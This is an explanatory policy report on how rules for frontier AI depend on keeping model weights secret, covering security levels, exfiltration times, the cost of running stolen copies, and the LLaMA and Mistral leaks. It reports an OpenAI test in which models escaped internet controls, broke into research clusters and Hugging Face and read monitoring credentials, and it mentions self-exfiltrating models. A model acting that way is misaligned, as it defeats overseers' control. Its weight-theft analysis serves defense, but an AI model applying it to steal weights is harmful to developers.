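# Secret model weights as an unstated premise of AI release, licensing and export rules

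## What model weights are and which rules rely on keeping them secret

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model acquires in training. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is a neural network, in effect a very long sequence of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the values by which the network multiplies its input. Training starts with more or less random values and adjusts them over many examples until the output is useful. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model.

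Many rules for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, work only while the developer alone holds the weights. A company can give a few chosen customers access before the rest, close an abusive user's account or take a model out of service. A government can license the developer or forbid it to send the weights abroad. These steps may have little or no effect on someone who runs a copy elsewhere. Whether states or criminals can copy weights cheaply and often is a separate question from how much the rules would still achieve if they could. Routine theft is a hypothesis, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025.

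### The file and the service

Brundage estimates in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a model with a trillion weights takes up a few terabytes, depending on how precisely the developer stores each number. A drive from an ordinary computer shop can hold that. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and points out that the weights are the product of all that spending, the training data and the engineers' improvements to the method. Anyone without the file has to repeat the work. Jason Clinton, who ran security at Anthropic, told VentureBeat for *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that an attacker who got the whole file would have "the entire neural network".

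Most people who use a frontier model never have access to its weights. The developer keeps the file on its own servers, or on those of a cloud company it has chosen, and users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. The server runs each request through the weights and sends back only the answer. Under API-only access, users have no other way to use the model. According to Brundage, almost all uses of AI, including most of what researchers inside the companies do, need no direct access to the weights.

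*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the theory behind this arrangement. A model is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which people can use. An API separates the two by letting people use the model without inspecting or copying it. Because every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can require users to log in, reject certain requests, monitor for abuse, ban offenders and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane calls these use controls. They depend on controls on modification and reproduction, because a user who can alter or rebuild the model can remove the use controls.

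Some developers release their model weights to the public. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released those of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) uses Kimi K3 to explain the term open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anybody may download, modify and run. Bengio and colleagues describe the steps between a fully closed model and a fully open one. Users may get access to the model inside a single application, then through an API, then with the option of fine-tuning it (training it further for their own purposes) on the developer's servers. The next step is to release the weights, and the last is to release the training code and data as well. The developer runs the model at every step until the weights are released, after which anyone can run it.

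A copied file also differs from stolen goods in ways that matter for law. The owner of a stolen car can see that it is gone, and the police can bring it back. Someone who copies weights leaves the original in place, perhaps with no trace, and can make more copies for the price of the storage. Shevlane points out that the source of shared information cannot revoke it later and that recipients can pass it on. Both difficulties apply equally to stolen information. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model from their pages, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for many casual users, but copies on private drives remain. A developer can fix a hosted model for every user at once but cannot fix a copy that someone has taken.

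### Access breach, weight theft and distillation

News reports tend to run together three kinds of loss that leave the developer in very different positions.

An access breach is unauthorised use of a model on the developer's or a host's servers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too risky for general release because of its skill at finding software flaws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got in on the day of the announcement. One of them worked as or for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked details of the company's earlier practice. Despite the word "leaked" in the headline, the article describes people using the model, not copying it. The group still had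 access on 23 April. By 28 April Anthropic had said that it had revoked the access, according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another case, in which criminals used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations. That is long enough to do serious harm, but the provider can end such access by cancelling the key.

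Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights, after which the developer cannot revoke access to the copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. These cases don't contradict the finding of no confirmed theft, because Bengio and colleagues list leakage and theft separately, but the distinction makes no difference to a rule that depends on secrecy.

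Distillation transfers capability without copying weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, defines it as training a second model on the outputs of a first so that it learns to replicate the first's knowledge and capabilities. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, traced the method to Google researchers who devised it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Developers now commonly use it to produce synthetic training data. They also distil their own models into cheaper ones, so the technique is not suspect in itself. It harms a developer when a competitor uses it in breach of the developer's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing this through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developer can close such accounts, but it cannot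 undo what the second model has already learned. The second model is still a new one, with its own weights, and is usually weaker than the first.

### Three situations after a theft

What a theft does to a rule depends on who ends up with the file.

A secret state copy is one that a single government holds without telling anyone. That government probably has plenty of chips and good reason to stop the file from spreading further. To everyone else, the weights look safe and the rules appear to be working. Claims about such copies are hard to check. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, inferred from how easily amateurs got in during the Discord episode that China must already have breached Mythos, but he pointed to no observed Chinese intrusion.

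Criminal groups that obtain stolen weights use and trade them. The developer may learn of the theft only when it sees attacks it cannot explain from its own logs. Price and hardware slow the spread, since a frontier model still takes substantial computing power to run (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

After a public leak, anyone can download the weights. This comes closest to an open-weight release, but it is worse because the developer may not have prepared the model for publication. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned versions of them for harm and reported that these did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. A model built to stay on a server may have had neither the testing nor the filtering, which is why Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen closed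 weights could bring the risks of open ones without the mitigations.

One of these situations can lead to another. An official can sell a government's copy, and a criminal can post one online. The weights can only spread further, because nobody can recall the copies.

### The premise and the tools that may depend on it

Weight confidentiality means that only the developer and any hosts it has chosen have a usable copy of the weights. A rule relies on weight confidentiality if it applies to the developer and works only because no one else can run the model.

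Both halves of that definition are necessary. A duty to report serious incidents acts on the developer, but the reports are just as informative after a theft, so the duty does not rely on secrecy. Screening of orders by laboratories that print DNA, an example Shevlane uses for another purpose, fails the first half because it acts on the laboratory, and a customer with a stolen model still has to pass it. A usage policy for a hosted model meets both halves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that when weights are public, the provider's policy "is a document, not a control". Many rules have several effects, some of which may rely on secrecy while others do not.

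Besides secrecy, restrictions on a closed model rely on no rival having published an equally capable one. If a rival has, the restrictions achieve little even if nobody has stolen the closed model's weights. Bengio and colleagues estimated early in 2026 that the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year. Secrecy therefore protects a closed model's lead over open models, and a theft eliminates whatever remains of that lead at the time.

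The tools at issue are these:

- Restricted licences: the developer hands the weights to approved people, who promise not to pass them on.
- Staged release: a few chosen users get access first and wider groups follow in steps.
- API-only access: users send requests and never receive the weights.
- Usage policies and safeguards: the developer forbids certain uses and backs the ban with filters, monitoring, account closures and refusals trained into the model.
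- Company safety frameworks: the developer commits itself to certain protections once a model reaches a certain level of capability.
- Recall and shutdown powers: the developer or an authority takes a model already in use out of use.
- Developer licensing: a government reviews or approves a model before its release.
- Export controls: a government forbids the transfer of weights to some countries, or requires a permit for it.

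### Four questions, worked on an account ban

Four questions bring out how far any of these tools relies on secrecy:

1. Whom does the rule bind?
2. What must that party alone hold for the rule to work?
3. Does the rule touch a holder outside?
4. What does it cost law-abiding users meanwhile?

Account bans are a simple example. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The grounds for a ban, listed in the company's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, include repeatedly violating its usage policy, breaching its terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location.

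A ban formally applies to the user, but Anthropic enforces it by having its servers refuse requests from that account. The rule therefore acts on Anthropic in practice, and it works only while nobody except Anthropic and its chosen hosts has the weights. Under that condition, a banned user loses access to Claude unless they sign up again under another name, a weakness unrelated to the weights. Anyone else with a copy of the weights can run Claude without an account, so a ban does not affect them.

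Anthropic bans some users by mistake. It received 398,000 appeals in those six months and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, since some people never appeal. The 11.4 million bans also don't measure how much misuse the company stopped, because the total includes people banned only for where they live.

The more widely stolen weights spread, the less useful the ban would be, though its drawbacks would stay the same. If one government held a secret copy, the ban would still work against nearly everyone else, because other banned users couldn't use either that copy or Anthropic's. If criminals traded copies, the people Anthropic most wants to keep out would be the most likely to find a substitute. If the weights leaked publicly, any banned user with the hardware, or the money to rent it, could keep using the model, while someone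 who lost an account by mistake and had neither would remain shut out.

### Why the premise often goes unstated

Much writing on these tools never mentions the premise, partly because researchers were asking how much a developer should share and with whom. That question treats every copy of a model as the result of a decision to share it. Shevlane lists defences against theft among the "obvious, preliminary methods" of keeping control, then turns to more elaborate ones. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warn that downloadable models can spread worldwide with "no way to retract them", and trace the danger to a poor decision about access. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by a US government agency, lists staged release, limits on APIs, licensing and export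 controls among the options. It concedes that the risks would persist if other countries allowed open release, but does not mention that somebody might steal the weights.

Lawmakers also have a legal reason to focus on large developers, since a statute has to address someone and these companies are easy to identify and have money to lose. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. Such a statute would not cover someone who stole the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds a similar gap in the debate over open models, a mismatch between the object that regulators control and the technical layer at which control would have to work. As RAND observes, developers also had commercial reasons to guard their weights long before regulators took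 an interest. This made it easy for rule-makers to assume that the weights would be guarded.

Several company safety frameworks and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI do state the premise, treating the security of the weights as a requirement in its own right.

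## How well frontier weights are guarded and what a thief needs to run them

Anyone who requires weights to be secured has to state how much security is enough. The usual terms for this come from RAND's 2024 study of how attackers could steal frontier model weights and what it would take to stop them.

### RAND's five security levels

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials. From the interviews and published cases, they compiled 38 ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights and sorted them into nine categories. Many are common computer crimes, such as breaking into software that nobody has updated or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others need little technical skill, such as bribing an engineer, getting an accomplice hired or breaking in armed. Attackers had already used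 the vast majority of these methods against real targets. A laboratory that blocks one category remains open to the others, so RAND concludes that defences have to be broad.

RAND also sorts attackers into five classes, according to the money, people, skill and prior access behind an operation. Each class can do everything the class below it can. For each class, the experts scored each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility), based on how likely a single operation is to succeed with that vector against an average technology company with only commonplace security. A defensive measure belongs to the lowest level whose attackers have a realistic chance of using the vector it blocks. For instance, eight vectors are probably beyond the three weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the stronger two, so a company that worries only about the weaker three can ignore them.

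The five security levels each correspond to one class of attacker:

- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 should stop the routine operations of the most capable state agencies.
- SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of those same agencies.

Criminals may therefore be able to copy the weights of a laboratory below SL3, and a state may be able to copy them secretly from any laboratory below SL5. A public leak can happen at almost any level, because a single holder of the file, inside or outside the company, can post it.

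Reaching a level does not guarantee that weights are safe, because the scores describe one attempt and an attacker who keeps trying has better odds. The experts agreed much more closely about weaker attackers than about states. RAND thinks its estimates may be too low, partly because the most advanced operations seldom become public. The scores date from 2024, before AI models could carry out a whole network attack by themselves.

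### What the highest level would take

Outsiders can't easily tell where a particular laboratory falls on this scale, because a company cannot safely publish the details of its defences. The clearest recent indication concerns the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of its requirements, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from the frontier laboratories. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, although neither necessarily endorses the text. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A group with those contacts would be unlikely to set that target if a laboratory had already reached SL5.

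The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. To defend against such an attacker, it calls for an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any outside network. The machines that need direct access to the weights sit in "weight enclaves" inside that network. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the laboratory has tested and signed in advance. Researchers who don't need direct access to the weights work in the rest of the network.

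Each enclave has a physical limit on outgoing data, and anything that exceeds the limit has to leave on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues intend the limit to keep the weights inside even if the other defences fail, so it is probably the most important measure in the draft for release, licensing and export rules.

The buildings would follow the rules US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for secret material, with shielding against stray radio signals and entrances that keep an intruder from slipping in behind an employee. Only people with the highest of five clearances could enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they could not be there alone. The chips also need to decrypt the weights only internally and keep them from the computer they are plugged into. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on that computer's processor for part of this protection, and chipmakers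 do not design commercial products to withstand physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so laboratories have to press chipmakers for them early.

These measures have drawbacks besides their cost. Training one model across several sites may be infeasible if large transfers have to travel on drives. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are thorough enough for the threat they describe, and think governments may have to help. A model on an air-gapped network also cannot answer the public over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues' draft is mainly about a laboratory that uses its best model for its own research, so API-only access remains a hard problem. RAND points out that a model serving customers has to be online, which limits how far the developer can isolate it.

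### The record of thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since.

That is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Most long-running intrusions of the kind that states favour go undiscovered for years. If a government copied a model in 2025, the theft might therefore not become public until the end of the decade.

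Companies can also keep quiet about breaches they discover. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, someone got into an online forum for OpenAI staff early in 2023 and took details of how the company designs its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, who learned of the breach from the New York Times the following year. The intruder apparently got no training data, algorithms or customer records.

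OpenAI was much more open about a failure in July 2026, when it was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. They gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, says the models could read 956 stored secrets, the passwords and keys that let people and programs into other systems. These included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

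OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, fixed the problems it knew about and resumed testing. It began shutting the tests down only on 19 July, after another alert and about seven weeks after the team first noticed the access. OpenAI had a system to read its models' written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimated that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

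OpenAI does not say in its account whether the models reached any weights. It quarantined the weights of the unreleased model that caused most of the trouble and has since tightened access to weights in its research systems. Both steps would make sense even without a theft, because the company had a dangerous model to contain and had just learned that its internal barriers were weak.

The incident resembles an insider attack more than an outside one, because the models started out on OpenAI's own machines, with fewer safeguards than the public version has. An outside thief would first have to get that far. But SL3 is supposed to cover insiders too, and RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. A malicious employee with the same administrator access might have had weeks to act. OpenAI would probably have struggled to meet SL3 at the time, at least in the affected part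 of its network. The plans for SL5 have a further gap, because Thiergart and colleagues list a model that copies itself out of the laboratory among the threats but leave specific defences against it to later drafts.

### A network break-in for $168

Stronger models also help attackers who start outside. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, measures this on cyber ranges, simulated company networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

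The costs were low. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had spent five months building the range with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. The institute's chief executive had expected the range to hold out for much longer.

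Several conditions made the test easier than a real theft. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. At a real laboratory, a careless step may alert somebody who can cut the connection. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks for the test, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The $168 covers only the use of the model, not the people who choose the target, the machines they work from or the hardware to run whatever they steal.

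Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". An attacker would presumably face problems closer to the elite ones at a laboratory that has closed off the easier routes.

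The test shows that careful configuration, with nobody on watch, no longer keeps out the best models, though it does not show that $168 buys a frontier model's weights. RAND's scale ranks attackers by the people, skill and money behind them. If a small gang can buy the work of a skilled team for a few hundred dollars, it moves up a class or more, at least in the digital part of the attack. A laboratory that would have held off such a gang in 2024 could then fail to do so in 2027 with the same defenses.

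For now, only the developer and the testers it trusts can use GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off. Someone with a stolen copy could run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, and could fine-tune it to weaken the refusals trained into it, which could make the next theft easier.

### Getting the file out

A thief who has broken in still has to copy out a very large file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a good home connection, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

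Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is an example of a larger file. The times below assume one byte per weight and a thief who can use the connection's full bandwidth.

| Outgoing speed | 1 trillion weights (1 TB) | 2.8 trillion weights (2.8 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 62 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 26 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 259 days |

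Developers can halve these times by storing each number in half a byte, which loses some accuracy. Storing each number in two bytes doubles the times.

A theft can take a weekend at the top speed, ending before anyone has looked into an odd alert, or months at the bottom speed, giving the defenders time to notice. This is why Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit around the weights. An intruder with administrator access may be able to change a limit set in software.

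A tight limit need not interfere with normal work, because a language model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. One megabit a second can carry about 20,000 English words a second. A laboratory that uses a model only for its own research might need no more than that, or a few times as much. A public service is harder to protect. If it sends out a hundred times as much text, it needs a 100-megabit connection, and a thief using a tenth of that could remove a terabyte in nine days. Large developers serve hundreds of millions of people and send out still more, so they would have to divide the traffic among many separate groups of servers, each with its own limit, and monitor the volume as well as cap it.

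Network limits can't stop someone from walking out with a drive, and RAND lists bribery, extortion and planted job applicants among the ways to get at the weights. The draft's rules against being alone with the machines address this danger, but they are also among the most burdensome to follow because every task near the weights takes two people.

### Running a stolen copy

A thief who has the file needs chips to run it, and Kimi K3 can be used to estimate how many. The developers of the leading closed models do not usually publish their size, so an open-weight model of known size is the best available stand-in. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and, according to Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, uses only 104 billion of them at any one step. It is a mixture of experts, a kind of model that sends each piece of text through only a few of its parts. This saves computation but not much memory,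 because the next piece may need different parts and so all the weights have to be ready.

At one byte each, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. Accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, typically hold between 80 and 300 gigabytes. Fifteen chips with 192 gigabytes each would hold the weights with little room to spare. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks AI hardware, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators. That recommendation is for serving many users at high speed, and a thief willing to accept slower output could use fewer.

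Rental prices depend on the chip, the contract and the state of the market. At an assumed $3 an hour each, 64 accelerators would cost $192 an hour, about $138,000 for a 30-day month and $1.7 million for a year. The bare minimum of 15 would cost about $32,000 a month. Buying 64 accelerators at an assumed $50,000 each, including a share of the servers and cabling, would cost $3.2 million before electricity. Even the yearly rent for 64 is a small fraction of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

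These sums would matter more to some of the three kinds of holder than to others. A government could easily afford them. Even a government short of accelerators because of US chip export controls can find 64 for a model it badly wants, though it would need thousands to offer the model to a whole economy. Its main difficulty is keeping the copy secret, because word is more likely to get out as more officials and companies use it.

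A large criminal group could afford the rent too, but it is less clear that it would want to. If GPT-6.2 Astra needs about as much hardware as Kimi K3, renting 64 accelerators for a single 15.4-hour attack would cost almost $3,000, compared with $168 for the AI Security Institute's median run. To match that cost per attack, the group would have to run about 18 attacks at once, around the clock, or sell the spare capacity. A stolen copy therefore suits a criminal business with many customers better than a lone hacker. The hacker would pay less for illegally resold access to a hosted model, as long as that model's safeguards did not block the attack.

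After a public leak, few people could run the model at home, so most would depend on somebody else to host it. Small hosting companies might do so openly in countries where nobody stops them, and enthusiasts would probably make reduced versions that need fewer chips and perform somewhat worse. Hardware requirements slow the spread at first but offer little lasting protection, because one host with 64 accelerators can serve a great many people.

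### How long a copy stays valuable

A stolen copy loses its advantage as open-weight models catch up, which seems to take only months for cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute found open-weight models six to ten months behind the frontier in tests during 2025, and a narrower gap in later tests. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the general lag at four months and the lag on a simulated 32-step network attack at about seven. The institute thinks its tests may slightly underrate open models, because nobody had tuned the models for the task. It also warns that open models may not match the most recent advances as quickly, and those comparisons came before GPT-6.2 Astra. If the newest closed models have widened the gap, a stolen copy of one would keep its value for longer.

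Open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, so a thief who wants to stay ahead of them has to steal a new model two or three times a year. Limiting outgoing traffic can make a theft pointless even if nobody catches the thief. At 1 megabit a second, a model the size of Kimi K3 would take more than eight months to copy, by which time an open-weight model might have overtaken it.

A state has reasons to steal a rival's model weights besides staying ahead. Its engineers can study how the rival built the model, look for weaknesses in systems that run on it, or fine-tune it for purposes the developer would have refused. Some of this work remains useful after the model has fallen behind newer ones.

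### How close cheap and routine theft is

The best evidence that theft is still rare is what criminals use. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available attack software used with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. If stolen frontier weights were circulating widely among criminals, some of these attacks would probably show signs of a stronger model. Criminals also have less reason to steal weights while cheaper options work so well.

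A laboratory is also a harder target than most of those victims. It has security staff and can use the same models as the attackers. OpenAI has tightened its internal controls since July. A thief has to get past people who are now looking for this kind of intrusion, move terabytes out unnoticed, and do it again within months.

However, the trend favours attackers. Models solved Zero Energy only eight months after a model first completed the weakly defended range. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote at the time that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record pace of software repairs, but two months later the centre was reporting a marked rise in attacks. Martin also notes that models from four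 leading companies reached real-world systems during tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The same companies guard the weights, and the amateurs who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview by guessing in April did not need advanced methods either.

On balance, a state or a large criminal group can already afford to run a stolen model. Stealing one is probably still difficult for criminals, and nothing public suggests that it is routine for anyone. The judgement about theft is much less certain for states, because a capable government has the means, would gain a great deal and would hide its success. A state could already have a stolen copy without any public evidence of it. For criminals, much depends on whether laboratories improve their defences faster than models improve at attacking them. Under the SL5 Task Force's own target, the strongest protection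 will not be available for at least a year, and perhaps three.

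## The LLaMA leak of 2023: a restricted licence after the copies spread

No theft of model weights has been publicly confirmed, so the best evidence of what happens to release rules after copies spread comes from leaks. The best-documented leak is that of LLaMA, which Meta began sharing with selected people in February 2023.

### A release to approved researchers

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At the time, other large companies gave access to their newest models only through a website or an API. Meta argued that restricted access was holding back research into why such models produce biased or false text, and offered researchers the weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company released the models under a non-commercial research licence. It would consider applicants from universities,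 governments, civil society and industrial laboratories case by case, and those it approved could download the weights.

The models were strong for their size. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that accompanied them, reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times as large. The 65-billion-parameter version was competitive with two leading models, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM.

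A restricted licence requires a looser kind of secrecy than an API does. The developer no longer has the only copy, but everyone who has one must promise not to pass it on and keep that promise. This gets harder as the number of recipients grows. Meta does not seem to have published how many people it approved. If there were 1,000, and each had a 0.1% chance of passing the files on, there would be about a 37% chance that nobody did.

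### The leak and the first copies

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrents let people fetch a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there was no central server for Meta to have shut down. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who could compare the leaked files with Meta's own, told The Verge that they matched (*Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*). Someone also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA to add the torrent link there, which Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes as mockery of the application process.

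Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and that the company still thought its release strategy struck the right balance. Meta refused to tell The Verge where the files had come from. Nobody reported a break-in, so the most likely source is someone Meta had approved, or someone who got the files from an approved user.

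People were running the copies within a day. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a 4 March post by a user who had loaded the smallest model in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a top gaming card could provide. The 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single data-centre chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. At half a byte per weight, the smallest model takes up 3.5 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop, and the largest takes up about 33. Even so, Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing power would be the main constraint, because most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version.

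LLaMA was also hard to use at first, because Meta had not trained it to hold a conversation. By 13 March, Stanford researchers had published Alpaca, a chatbot they made by training a LLaMA model on answers from text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. Stanford may well have got its weights directly from Meta, but anyone with a leaked copy could use the same method.

### Takedown notices and closed applications

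Meta first asked websites to remove the copies. Within days Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, circulated a notice in which Meta called one user's copy an unauthorised distribution, and he warned others against uploading the weights. That user's page went offline.

Requests of this kind rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. A copyright owner tells a website that a user is infringing the copyright, and the site is protected from liability if it removes the material promptly. The site therefore has a strong reason to comply and little reason to check whether the claim is valid.

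Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, named one GitHub repository, llama-dl. Meta's agent asserted that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Llama-dl held a script for downloading the weights from elsewhere, not the weights themselves. Removing it made LLaMA harder to find through GitHub but did not affect the torrent or copies people had already saved.

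A user can contest a removal by filing a counter notice. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the site then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner takes legal action. But the user has to give a name and address, which deters anyone who wants to stay anonymous. Many removals probably stand for that reason, whether or not the copyright claim is valid. The user can also post the files again on another site under another name.

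Meta chose not to close applications, and Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reported on 8 March that the company would continue its open research practices. Turning applicants away would have achieved little by then, because they could download the torrent. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, said the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Researchers who followed the rules had to wait for approval, and start-ups that followed them could not use LLaMA in a product. Biderman worried that, in the longer term, companies would trust academics less and share fewer models with them.

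### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread widely, given how few protections the release had.

Their questions addressed whether the weights would stay secret, a premise that many later rules leave unstated. They asked what Meta had done before the release to assess how likely LLaMA was to spread beyond its authorised recipients, and what would follow if it did. They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what it had done to trace the copies, and whether it had considered instead offering access through an API or a restricted environment on its own servers. A developer that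 has to answer such questions before a release has to plan for a leak.

The senators wanted answers by 15 June. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but restated the company's commitment to open science. It also reported that experts feared the letter would endanger open-source AI. No formal reply appears to be public.

On 18 July Meta published the weights of Llama 2, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, for anyone who accepted its terms. The new licence allowed many commercial uses. It replaced a restricted licence that had been company policy for less than five months and had held in practice for a week. It is unclear how much the leak influenced this change. Meta's researchers had already written in February that they planned to release larger models, and the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered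 open models key to its commercial success. Most people with a leaked LLaMA now had little reason to keep using it, since they could lawfully download a newer model for free.

### A second leak, from a customer

A model called "miqu" appeared on 4chan in early 2024. Users guessed that it came from the French developer Mistral, and some suspected the company of leaking it on purpose. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then acknowledged that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning it stored its numbers less precisely to save memory, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark of origin.

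A watermark can help a developer prove where a copy came from, and perhaps which customer had it. That may make other customers more careful, but it does not retrieve the copy.

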